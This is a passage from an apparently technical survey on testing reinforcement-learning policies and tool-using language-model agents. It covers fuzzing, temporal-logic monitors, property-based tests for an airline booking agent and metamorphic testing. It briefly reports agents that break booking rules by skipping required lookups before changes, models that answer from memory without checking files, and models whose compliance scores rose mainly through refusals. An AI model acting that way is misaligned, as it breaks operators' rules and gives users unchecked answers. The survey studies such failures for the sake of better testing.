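The language model's smaller budget doesn't explain its result on NN. A random search that needs 39 simulations on average should succeed within 100 about nine times in ten, and the language model succeeded once. Its perfect score on NNx is also less impressive than it looks, because an uninformed first guess was enough to find that counterexample. The smaller model found it on the first try even when the prompt contained no names and no formula. The names of a controller's inputs are little help in finding where its training went wrong, and the older numerical tools still seem the better choice for learned policies.

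The table also shows that a failed search proves little. Random sampling found nothing on NNβ, NNx and SC in up to 15,000 simulations each, although counterexamples exist. It also never found a violation of the 120 speed limit, which takes only full throttle and no brake, because a random sample rarely has several throttle settings near the maximum at once. Kundu and colleagues distinguish falsification from formal verification, which tries to prove that no violation exists. When a falsifier finds nothing, the result shows only that this method found no violation with this budget and these input ranges.

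### When the reward is the only specification

Many learned policies have no requirement written as a formula. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. After each action the policy receives a number, the reward, and training favours actions that raise the total. Developers often write down nothing else about what the policy should do.

A reward is a poor specification because it doesn't separate acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. In Mountain Car, a common test problem, a car loses one point per step until it climbs out of a valley. A total of −130 means that it took about 130 steps, but the reward doesn't define whether that is acceptable. The reward may also favour the wrong behaviour. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spaceship that hits the ground at high speed because its reward puts too much weight on landing fast.

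Testers add a crash check, which catches safety failures such as a robot that falls over or a car that hits the one ahead. They can use this implicit oracle without knowing the best action. Poor but safe choices are harder to detect. A car that brakes sharply every few seconds on an empty road, or a robot arm that wastes energy, never triggers the check, and testers have no list of the best actions to compare with.

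The line between the two is not always clear. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, count it as a safety failure if the Mountain Car takes more than 200 steps or if Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that has to swing up to a target height, scores below −100, though both thresholds limit how long the task takes.

### MDPFuzz and its replication

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, applied it to policies that make a sequence of decisions. Here the input is the start state, such as the initial positions of the cars. MDPFuzz first samples a pool of start states and measures how much the total reward changes when it nudges each one slightly. It then repeats four steps:

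1. Pick a start state from the pool, with a higher chance for those where a nudge changed the reward more.
2. Alter it slightly and run the policy.
3. Record a failure if the crash check fires.
4. Otherwise, keep the altered state in the pool if its reward is lower than the original's, or if the run looks new.

To decide whether a run looks new, MDPFuzz estimates how probable its sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \ldots$ is, given the earlier runs:

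$$d = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

Two Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters, estimate the densities $p$. A value of $d$ below a threshold counts as new. This is a form of coverage over the states that the policy passes through, not the activity inside its network. Pang and colleagues compared twelve-hour campaigns on four systems and reported more failures with this guidance than without it.

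Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) could not confirm this in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. They found serious bugs in the published code. In one of the four systems, the program stored references to the start states instead of copies. The states changed during each run, so the pool filled up with end states, and altering those mostly gives very short runs. The program also calculated the altered states but then ran the original ones. In another system, about 20% of the alterations changed nothing. The version without coverage existed for only one system, and it still calculated coverage without using it, which slowed it down and made the comparison unfair.

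Mazouni and colleagues then wrote their own implementation, added three systems and a random baseline, and varied the coverage settings. In most cases the version without coverage found more failures. Computing time may be part of the reason, since every run requires many density calculations. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) found that analysing one run of a simulated humanoid robot took about 553 seconds, and they switched the coverage off for that system. They still cite the replication by Mazouni and colleagues as confirming that the coverage strategy is effective, which is close to the opposite of its conclusion.

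Without coverage, MDPFuzz relies on the reward, and for a well-trained policy the reward may have nothing to offer either. In Cart Pole, a policy balances a pole on a moving cart and gets one point per step, up to 500. Every successful run scores exactly 500, so a start that nearly failed looks the same as an easy one. This is the same difficulty as the gearbox plateaus. Lin and colleagues counted the tests needed to find a first failure in policies that fail in fewer than 0.5% of random tests:

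| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 |
| Hardest tasks first | 63 | 70 | 444 |

The paper's own method, "hardest tasks first", starts with the cases that a person expects to be difficult, such as a cart that starts far off centre and moving fast, then spreads later tests evenly over the remaining space. It uses no reward, but it relies on the person's guess. That guess was slightly off for Mountain Car, where the method concentrated on position −0.5 but the failures lay near −0.3.

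MDPFuzz did well on Mountain Car because low-reward successes surround the failures there and lead the search towards them. But the count of 96 runs leaves out the 2,000 successful random runs that MDPFuzz received as its initial pool. Including them, MDPFuzz needed about 2,100 runs, roughly as many as random testing. At this policy's failure rate, 2,000 random runs would more likely than not have contained a failure already.

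All these searches, including falsification with temporal logic, can also return tests that no controller could pass. If the car ahead stops instantly, five metres in front of a controller driving at 30 m/s, the crash is not evidence of a fault in the controller. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by running each candidate test on several policies and keeping it only if at least one passes. Among the tests they keep, they prefer those that most of the other policies fail. Requiring at least one pass reliably removes impossible tests, but it also removes any solvable test that defeats every policy in the set, and those may be the tests a tester most wants.

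### A challenger as the oracle

Differential testing compares two programs that should do the same job and investigates where they disagree. He et al. use it to find a policy's safe but poor choices. Their method, Delta, trains a second policy on recordings that safety testing has already produced. This avoids training one from scratch, which can take weeks for a large system.

Delta first fuzzes the policy for two hours to find crashes and saves every run. It then trains a second policy, the challenger, on those recordings alone, without any new interaction with the environment. Finally it starts both policies from the same states and reports an "optimality bug" in the original whenever

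$$R_{\text{challenger}} > R_{\text{original}} + \delta,$$

where $R$ is the total reward. He and colleagues set $\delta = 0$ in all their experiments. Across five simulated tasks, the best type of challenger found an average of 2,518 such bugs per task.

That number is much less alarming than it sounds, because with $\delta = 0$, a Mountain Car that reaches the top one step later than the challenger counts as a bug. Two different policies that are equally good overall will each beat the other from many start states, and every start from which the policy under test loses counts as a bug. In Acrobot, for example, the challenger was slightly worse than the original on average (−84.2 against −81.3), yet this task produced the most bugs, 5,450. Many bugs were also near-duplicates. The 3,752 in Mountain Car fell into 58 cells of a grid over the start states, and the original policy's runs from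 them showed only three or four patterns of behaviour.

The challenger's better runs were still useful for repair. When He and colleagues trained the original policies further on them, the average reward rose on all five tasks, by 12% for a two-legged walking robot. A new two-hour search for crashes found 265 failures in Acrobot, down from 1,184, and none in Cart Pole. He and colleagues compared the retrained policies with the untouched ones, so some of the gain may come from extra training of any kind.

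For environments with random disturbances, Delta runs each policy five times from the same start and reports a bug only if a statistical test finds the challenger's rewards higher at the 5% level. On a hopping robot in random wind, Delta reported 88 bugs, compared with 1,739 without wind. Part of the drop is because each start takes ten runs instead of two, so fewer starts can be tested with the same amount of computation. If the policies were equally good, the test would still flag up to one start in twenty by chance.

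He and colleagues also argue that a challenger that fails to win confirms that the original is close to optimal. This is the same mistake as treating a failed search for violations as proof that there are none. The challenger learned from the original's runs, so if the original never tried a better route, the challenger has probably never seen one. A win is also only as meaningful as the reward. If the car's reward counted only speed, a challenger that tailgates would beat a careful driver, and the careful driving would be reported as a bug.

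### Old failures counted as new

A policy's training log already contains thousands of runs, many of them failures, and several methods use it to predict which start states will lead to failure. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found two problems with earlier evaluations of these methods.

The labels in the log record what the policy did at that stage of training, and the finished policy may behave differently. Xu and colleagues re-ran the logged cases with the finished policies, and the verdict changed for 2.0% of them in a parking task, 7.9% for a humanoid robot and 10.0% for DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car on a simulated track. Parking failures are rare, so even a 2.0% change can affect most of them. Of the roughly 115 recorded parking failures that were re-run, 71 now passed, so a method that predicted the log perfectly would be wrong about most of the failures it reported.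 Not all of the changes come from learning, however. For the humanoid, 439 cases went from fail to pass and 406 from pass to fail, which looks more like chance in single runs.

The other problem is that some searches start from the recorded failures and may submit them again. In one search on DonkeyCar, an average of 36.8 of the 50 proposed tests failed, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of failures in the log and only 3.8 were new.

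Xu and colleagues therefore counted only new failures when they tested their own method, DreamTest. It learns a world model from the log, which predicts step by step what the policy will do and how its surroundings will respond. For each candidate start state, DreamTest plays out several imagined runs and scores how likely they are to end in failure. The real simulator then checks the 50 most promising candidates. This table gives the average number of new failures among those 50, using the best search method for each predictor:

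| Task | DreamTest | Best competing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The humanoid difference is not statistically significant. In parking and DonkeyCar, MDPFuzz found fewer than one new failure with or without coverage, about the same as random testing. Fifty runs is very few for a method that its inventors ran for twelve hours, so these results are better evidence about testing on compute-heavy simulators than about fuzzing in general.

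To count as new, a failure only needs a start state that differs from that of each logged failure in at least one number after rounding to four decimal places, so a car that starts a millimetre to the left could qualify. Xu and colleagues also grouped the failures by how the runs unfolded. The DonkeyCar search that mostly replayed old failures covered an average of 1.1 groups, compared with 4.8 when DreamTest instead ranked a fresh pool of random tracks.

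## Can property-based testing check a language-model agent's actions?

Ana's scenario tests one refusal with one fixed booking. Property-based testing replaces the fixed details with a program that generates new ones for every test. Koen Claessen and John Hughes invented the method in 1999 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. In *Property-Based Testing with QuickCheck*, Hughes (2014) demonstrates it on an Erlang function that deletes an item from a list. The tester writes a rule instead of example lists. The rule is that deleting any number X from any list L must leave a list without X.

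A generator draws random values for X and L, and the tool checks the rule on each pair. Erlang's function removes only the first copy of an item, so the test fails on any list that contains X twice. If the generator draws X = 3 and L = [8, 3, −5, 3, 12], the tool shrinks this failing case by dropping items and making numbers smaller. It reruns the test after each change and keeps the change only if the test still fails. It might end with X = 0 and L = [0, 0], which makes the cause obvious.

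Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the general form as

$$\forall x \in X:\ \mathrm{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x)).$$

The property $P$ must hold for $x$ and the program's output $f(x)$, for every input $x$ that meets the precondition. The test checks only a sample, by default 100 inputs in the Python library Hypothesis, so a pass doesn't prove the property. A generator that draws invalid inputs will usually cause false alarms.

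Some bugs appear only after several calls in a certain order, so stateful property-based testing generates sequences of calls. Hughes's Chalmers slides, *Property-based testing, race conditions, and QuickCheck*, describe a database fault that hit the payments company Klarna every other month for a year. More than six weeks of work had gone into investigating suspected causes, such as files over 1 GB. Generated sequences reproduced the fault with one record and five calls, and the fix took less than a day.

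To test an agent, the generator has to produce the start state and the customer's side of the conversation. It can't produce the tool calls, because choosing them is the agent's job.

### Random customers for the airline agent

This test uses Hypothesis and, again, invented helpers for the booking system and the customer:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

cases = st.fixed_dictionaries({
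    "cabin":   st.sampled_from(["basic economy", "economy", "business"]),
    "hours":   st.integers(0, 72),      # since booking
    "insured": st.booleans(),
    "reason":  st.sampled_from(["change of plan", "illness", "weather"]),
    "insists": st.integers(0, 5),       # times the customer asks again
})

@given(cases)
def test_cancellation(case):
    run = Airline(case).chat(Customer(case))
    eligible = confirmed = False
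    for event in run.events:
        if event.is_lookup:
            eligible = eligible or may_cancel(event.result, case["reason"])
        elif event.is_yes:
            confirmed = confirmed or eligible
        elif event.is_cancellation:
            assert confirmed
```

In words, the agent must never cancel unless it has already looked up the reservation, the result showed that the rulebook allows the cancellation, and the customer said "yes" after the lookup. The function `may_cancel` checks the booking and the stated reason against the four grounds. The rulebook is unclear on whether cancelling needs a "yes", but this property requires one.

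The check has to match each lookup with its own result, which is easy to get wrong. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes a program that labelled older runs of the benchmark and matched lookups with results by ID number. Most runs reuse these numbers, so the program paired some completed actions with unrelated results.

If the generator drew every value equally often, about 29% of the bookings would be ineligible, and a tester concerned mainly with forbidden cancellations would want a higher share. If it also varied whether the customer had flown, it could produce an impossible case, such as a booking made an hour ago for a flight that left yesterday. Preventing this requires a constraint between two inputs, which Naziri and colleagues call relational, and that usually requires a custom generator. Each test case also needs its own database. IntellAgent, which generates tests from a graph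 of the rules, creates one for each task, whereas all tasks in τ³-bench, a later version of τ²-bench, share a single database, according to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026).

### The same property in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic has the operators of signal temporal logic but counts positions in a list instead of seconds. Let $L$ be a lookup that shows the booking is eligible, $Y$ the customer's "yes" to the cancellation, and $C$ the call to `cancel_reservation`. The property is

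$$\neg C\ \,W\ \,\big(L \wedge (\neg C\ \,W\ \,Y)\big).$$

The operator $W$, "weak until", means the left side holds until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. The formula therefore forbids $C$ before $L$ and, after $L$, before $Y$. Unlike the formulas for the car, it gives only true or false here, so a search has no robustness value to follow.

An agent that refuses every request satisfies this formula perfectly. The test suite needs a second property, which requires a cancellation once an eligible customer has confirmed:

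$$G\big(L \rightarrow G(Y \rightarrow F\,C)\big).$$

$Y$ can be hard to determine because customers agree in words, not through a tool call. In a test, the simulated customer can follow a script and record when it agrees, but a real customer's words have to be interpreted. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that blocks forbidden tool calls while an agent runs, uses a language model to label the task and any tool outputs written in prose, so the labels can be wrong even though the formula is exact. Another system, PCAS, looks for phrases from a list of keywords, and would probably miss "sure, go ahead" if that phrase weren't on the list.

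### Why the call alone is not enough

A simpler check that looks only at the call the agent is about to make can't work for cancellations. The call contains a reservation number, which is the same whether the customer is ill or has changed plans.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, counted how often this happens. They split the airline rulebook into 43 rules by hand and marked each one according to what a checker would have to see. The arguments of the call settle 14 rules. The other 29 depend on earlier dialogue or lookups, including all five rules on cancelling. Their labels also allow a finer split:

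| Part of the rulebook | Arguments are enough | Needs a lookup, no dialogue | Needs the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Booking | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Changing a booking | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Cancelling | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Refunds and compensation | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 14 | 10 | 19 |

The middle column matters because a checker could query the database itself and then evaluate 24 of the 43 rules without reading any conversation, though it still couldn't detect whether the agent had done the lookup.

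Some labels are debatable. Kang and colleagues say that three of the 29 could arguably move to the first column, leaving 26. But the first column also includes the rule that a change must not alter the trip's origin or destination, which a checker can hardly apply without knowing the original booking. "About two thirds" is a fair summary.

They also prove that a check on the call alone must make mistakes. Let $A$ be the call, $H$ everything that came before it, and $p(H,A)$ the probability that the call complies with the rules given both. If a checker sees only $A$ and outputs a probability, its smallest possible average squared error is

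$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid A)\big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the error added by ignoring the history. Suppose half the customers with identical calls are clearly eligible and half clearly aren't. The first term is then zero and the second is 0.25, the same error as answering "50%" every time.

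Existing runs suggest that the airline property would fail often. Kang and colleagues found that, on tasks that require a change to the database, GPT-5.4 skipped a required lookup before 33.8% of its completed changes, compared with 18.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports at least one rule violation in 123 of 164 airline and retail runs by GLM-4.7-Flash, and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both of these models are small. The counts also cover every rule, so many of the violations may be minor.

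### Shrinking a case that fails only sometimes

Suppose the airline test fails for an insured economy customer who booked 61 hours ago, has changed plans and asks four more times. To find out which of these details matter, the shrinker removes the insurance and runs the case again.

If the simpler case fails 30% of the time, a single rerun has a 70% chance of passing, which would make the shrinker wrongly keep the insurance as necessary. With ten reruns, the chance that all pass falls to $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, but 50 such candidates would take up to 500 conversations.

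Keeping a candidate as soon as one of its ten runs fails can also make the shrinker drift from a common failure to a rare one. A candidate that fails only 5% of the time still has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, so the tester can end up with a small case that hardly ever fails. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses this for systems such as lift controllers by replacing the single rerun with repeated runs and a statistical comparison. A later section discusses how many runs such a comparison needs.

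The reruns must also be independent. If the first run cancels the booking and nobody restores the database, the next run tests a different situation. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends restoring exactly the same state before each run.

QuickCheck's users met this problem long before language models, in parallel programs that fail only with certain timings. *PropEr and determinism of statem scenario execution*, a 2012 post to an Erlang mailing list, describes a night of testing on a fast machine that ended with a 70-step test case, too large to debug. *Finding Race Conditions in Erlang with QuickCheck and PULSE* (Claessen, Palka and colleagues, 2009) addresses such bugs with PULSE, a scheduler that chooses the timing at random but can replay it exactly.

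The nearest equivalent for an agent is to fix the random seed or replay the model's recorded replies, but neither works as well. Once the shrinker shortens the customer's messages, a recorded reply may answer something no longer in them. With a fixed seed, a smaller case can pass by luck and will then pass every time.

Rare failures are also hard to find. Hughes's *How I found 5 race conditions* lists five Erlang database bugs with failure probabilities between 0.10% and 0.55%. A default run of 100 tests would miss a bug with a 0.10% failure probability about nine times in ten. QuickCheck can run thousands of database calls cheaply, but thousands of conversations with a large model are expensive.

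### AgentLTL: right answers, wrong procedure

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, built a language for checking recorded tool calls with temporal logic. Each entry in a trace contains the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position. The language has three kinds of building block:

- basic conditions on calls, such as "the agent called `search` with this argument", "A came before B" or "the agent called C exactly twice";
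- temporal operators, so that $G(\text{search} \rightarrow F\,\text{cite})$ requires a citation at some point after every search;
- quantifiers, which repeat a condition for every value found in the trace, as in "the agent eventually closes every file it opened".

Users can add their own yes-or-no functions for anything else. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the share of the total weight that belongs to satisfied rules:

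$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{weight of violated rules}}{\text{weight of all rules}}.$$

The same rules can block a call before it runs, but only if the trace so far proves a violation. For example, a monitor can block a cancellation that comes before the lookup. It can't enforce "the agent must eventually cancel" this way, because the agent might still cancel at any point before the run ends.

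To measure models, Elkoussy and Perez wrote 12 types of task with loops, branches and lists. The prompt describes the procedure, and the tools do fixed arithmetic under names such as `tool_a`. A program computes the correct sequence of calls and derives the rules from it. They tested seven models with 360 runs each. Four of them show the pattern:

| Model | Right final answer | Passed checks on exact arguments | Passed checks on number of calls | Passed checks on overall order |
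|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 99.6% | 98.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 96.1% | 95.0% | 15.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 95.7% | 93.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 94.4% | 88.9% | 68.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always got the right answer but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B did best on these checks but got the wrong answer more than half the time.

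But many of the order failures look harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always made the right calls with the right arguments. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the failures to models that skip steps or send several calls at once. The tools have no side effects, so applying the same tool to every item of a list at once gives the same answer as applying it to one item at a time. An airline agent that cancels a booking before looking it up, however, has made a real mistake. Models in the benchmark often depart from a prescribed order, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often they do so when the order matters.

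The results of blocking support the same conclusion. In one setting, the system blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it exactly. Compliance rose for five of the seven models. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points, but only because two models improved a lot, while the other five got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 71.1%.

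Elkoussy and Perez also asked three models where particular functions and classes are defined in 16 public Python projects. The models could list directories and open files. A rule required every file and function named in the answer to appear in something the model had opened. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B gave the right answer in 49.7% of runs and Gemma-4-31B in 48.8%, but none of those answers met the rule. The models probably remembered much of this code from training. Across all three models, the share of correct answers fell from 52% for the most popular projects to 24% for the least popular.

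This procedural error is more serious because a remembered location may be out of date. An airline agent would make the same error if it accepted the customer's stated fare class without checking, even if the fare class happened to be correct. However, an answer of "I don't know" passes the rule because it names no files. A stricter prompt raised the pass rates of the two larger models mostly through such refusals.

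AgentLTL's traces contain only tool calls, so it can check that a lookup came before a cancellation but not that the customer said "yes". To check that, a tester would have to add the customer's messages to the trace as events.

### Who writes the properties?

In AgentLTL's benchmark, a program derived the rules from a known correct run. An airline has only its written rulebook, which has to be translated into testable properties. Language models are obvious candidates for the translation.

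Naziri and colleagues studied how well language models write property-based tests for ordinary software, using ten programs that included the database PostgreSQL, the compiler GCC and the machine-learning library PyTorch. Of the two existing tools they tested, Agentic-PBT did better. It directs a coding agent to read the code and documentation, write properties and generators, run the tests, and revise any test that seems to have raised a false alarm. For 78% of the tests, the property came from the documentation.

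They sent 180 bug reports to the programs' maintainers. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed after the model's training data ended. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected 3, and most of the others had no reply yet. The 65 confirmations are strong evidence that model-written properties find real bugs. The rate of false alarms is less clear, because maintainers had confirmed or rejected only half of the 136. In an earlier evaluation of Agentic-PBT on Python packages, its developers reviewed 50 reported bugs and judged 28 to be real.

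Bug reports also can't show what the tests missed. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. Ordinary random inputs almost never trigger these bugs, so a model has to find the relevant rule in the documentation and write an input generator that targets it. A test counts as finding a bug if it fails on the faulty library and passes once that bug is fixed. Models told to write property-based tests found 42.1% to 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% with these instructions, but when given an open-ended request for a failing test, it stopped after exposing one bug.

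The skill of extracting rules from a document should carry over to an airline rulebook, but much else in PBT-Bench may not. The benchmark accepts only bugs that appear every time the right input occurs, so it excludes intermittent failures such as an agent breaking a rule in 5% of conversations. Its scoring also needs a copy of the program without the bug, and nobody can remove a single unwanted behaviour from a neural network so cleanly. About a quarter of the bugs need sequences of calls or comparisons between runs, which is closer to an agent's work, but the test, rather than the program being tested, determines the calls.

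An audit by Kang and colleagues provides more direct evidence. GPT-5.4 turned the airline rulebook into checklists, one for each tool that changes the database, and another model call reviewed them. The researchers then compared the checklists with the 43 rules by hand. The checklists had 34 rules exactly right and 8 partly right, and they omitted the ban on changing cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip. They also gave a baggage allowance of three free bags instead of four and included two requirements with no basis in the rulebook. The checklists are a good first draft, but a tester who used them without checking them would miss one kind of forbidden change and raise false alarms about other changes.

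Translating into formal languages may be harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from prose into a planning language had the right meaning. The planning language isn't temporal logic, and newer models may do better, but a formula such as $\neg C\ W\ (L \wedge (\neg C\ W\ Y))$ is easy to get subtly wrong and hard for an airline manager to review. It is probably safer for the manager to approve the rule in words, along with a few short runs that should pass or fail.

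Generators need review as well. In *Ephyra*, Keles (2026) lets coding agents write them, then checks 10,000 generated inputs and some of the smaller inputs that the shrinker would try against a validity rule. The agents also try to raise measures of variety and code coverage, but Keles found that they sometimes did so without improving the tests. In the airline example, an agent rewarded for variety could generate thousands of customers with different names who all hold business-class tickets, and none would test a refusal.

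## What can be tested when the correct action is unknown?

The property for the airline agent works because the function `may_cancel` can check whether the rulebook allows each cancellation. Nobody can write a function that gives the right speed on a wet road, which depends on the tyres, the traffic and how far the driver can see. But most people would agree that a car shouldn't speed up because it has started to rain. A tester can check this without knowing the right speed, by simulating the same drive in dry weather and in rain and comparing the car's speeds.

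This method is metamorphic testing. The tester runs the policy on one input (the source test), changes the input in a known way (the follow-up test), runs the policy again, and checks a rule about how the two behaviours should compare. The rule is a metamorphic relation. If $f(x)$ is the recorded run on input $x$, the relation has the form

$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2) \ \Rightarrow\ R_{\text{out}}\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big).$$

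In the example, $R_{\text{in}}$ requires the second drive to be the first one with rain added, and $R_{\text{out}}$ requires the car to go no faster in the second. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) contrasts such relations with invariants, which must hold in every run. The ten-metre rule is an invariant, so one run can violate it, whereas violating a metamorphic relation takes at least two.

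*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method as a way to use tests that had already passed to find further errors. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily check that a path is the shortest. But the shortest distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so a second run, from B to A, can expose an error in the first. A correct program can violate this relation if the network has one-way links, so the tester has to restrict the relation to networks without them.

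### Three relations for the car and the airline

| Change to the input | Relation between the two runs |
|---|---|
| Add rain | $\bar v_2 \le \bar v_1 + \varepsilon$ |
| Reword the customer's request | $B_2 = B_1$ |
| Mirror the scene left to right | $\theta_2 = -\theta_1 \pm \varepsilon$ |

Here $\bar v$ is the average speed over a stretch of road, $B$ is the set of bookings at the end, $\theta$ is the steering angle (positive to the left), and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. If the policy steers 5° left in one scene, it should steer about 5° right in the mirror image. This test makes sense on an empty road but not at a German junction, where the mirrored traffic would drive on the wrong side.

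The rain relation compares speeds over the same stretch of road because a car that slows down in the rain soon falls behind where it was in the dry run. After a minute, the car in the dry run may be in a bend while the car in the rain is still on the straight, so a difference in their speeds at that moment could be due to the bend rather than the rain.

With the same invented helpers as before, a test of the second relation is short:

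```python
def test_rewording(case, new_wording):
    first = Airline(case).chat(Customer(case))
    second = Airline(case).chat(Customer(case, wording=new_wording))
    assert first.bookings == second.bookings
```

Each run again gets its own copy of the database, because a reworded cancellation request would change live data. Chen and colleagues wanted testers to use the method on live systems too, but only with follow-up tests that leave the data unchanged. Rehan's invariance tests also reword requests, but they take the expected decision from a specification, whereas this test has none. It must assume that the request has only one acceptable outcome, because a customer who asks for "any morning flight" could get a different flight each time without any error.

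### Driving tests from edited images

Early metamorphic tests of driving networks used single camera images. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three of the best networks from a competition run by the online school Udacity. The networks predicted a steering angle from each image. *DeepTest* changed the images in nine ways, including brightness, blur, rotation, fog and rain, and required the steering to stay similar. It reported thousands of erroneous behaviours. That count depends on how much the steering was allowed to change, and some edits, such as shifting the image sideways, could reasonably call for slightly different steering.

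People wrote the relations for these early tests by hand. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, instead used language models to derive relations from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. Their system, AutoMT, has four steps:

1. Three language models each rewrite a rule as a Given–When–Then relation, and a checking step keeps the best version. For example: given that the car approaches an intersection, when AutoMT adds a red light, then the car should slow down. The only permitted outcomes are slowing down, turning left, turning right and carrying on as before.
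2. For each recorded clip, a model that can read images describes the road, the weather and nearby objects. The system then picks a relation that fits.
3. An image editor adds the object or changes the weather, and a video generator turns the edited picture into a short clip.
4. The driving model predicts speed and steering for both clips, and a program checks the relation.

Three experts in metamorphic testing rated how well the relations matched the traffic rules. They agreed or strongly agreed that the relations matched in 93.3% of the ratings for Germany and 94.4% for California. These percentages fit 90 ratings per region, so each expert probably rated 30 relations per region, not all 110.

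A relation can match its rule and still be wrong for a particular clip. One relation requires the car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which makes no sense if the car is already doing 40. Liang and colleagues rely on the second step to avoid such clips. Image editing was a bigger problem. Only 40.7% of the German follow-up tests and 47.9% of the Californian ones passed the automated validity checks, mostly because the intended change didn't show up properly in the image.

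Liang and colleagues tested six fairly simple driving models, which they had trained on the two datasets that supplied the clips. AutoMT's violation rate ranged from 9.1% to 27.8%, depending on the model and region. Nine relations that people had written for earlier studies gave rates of 4.9% to 16.3%, and AutoMT's rate was higher for every model in both regions.

A higher violation rate is only better if the extra violations are real. To find out, Liang and colleagues showed 118 pairs of clips to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the model's predicted motion was reasonable:

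| | Drivers: unreasonable | Drivers: reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation held | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The relations' verdicts matched the drivers' in 66.2% of cases. This is a modest success, since random verdicts with the same totals would match about half the time. By the drivers' judgement, a third of the violations were false alarms (14.8% of cases, out of 44.1%), and the relations missed 39% of the unreasonable motions. However, the drivers often disagreed with one another, so their judgement is a rough standard too.

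In one of the misses, the system added a red light and the car slowed down, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop. In one of the false alarms, the system added snow and the car kept its speed, which the drivers thought was fine. The weaker relation "snow must not raise the speed" would have avoided that false alarm, but it would also pass a car that doesn't slow down in a blizzard. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes a general tension between weak relations, which miss failures, and strong ones, which raise false alarms.

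### Reworded questions and requests

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations for language tasks from earlier papers. Under the most common kind, a harmless change to the text should leave the answer the same. They built 36 relations into a tool called LLMorph and tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on samples from four benchmarks. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two people or things.

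The models violated the relation being tested in 18% of about 561,000 tests. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3.1 and 21% for Hermes 2, but it varied much more between relations, from almost 0% to 80%. All three models are old now, and current ones would probably violate the relations less often.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o was asked what features glaciers form. The passage it was given said that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, but didn't answer the question, so the correct answer was "unknown", which GPT-4o gave. When the paper's tool added extra spaces to the text, GPT-4o answered "cirque".

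The researchers also read more than 900 of the violations and judged 62% of them to be real faults. The share of false alarms varied by relation and task, from 0% to 70%. Many came from changes that went too far, such as a "misspelling" that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others came from errors in comparing the two answers. For example, the tool counted "son" and "successor" as different, although both correctly describe the relationship between Charles I and Charles II.

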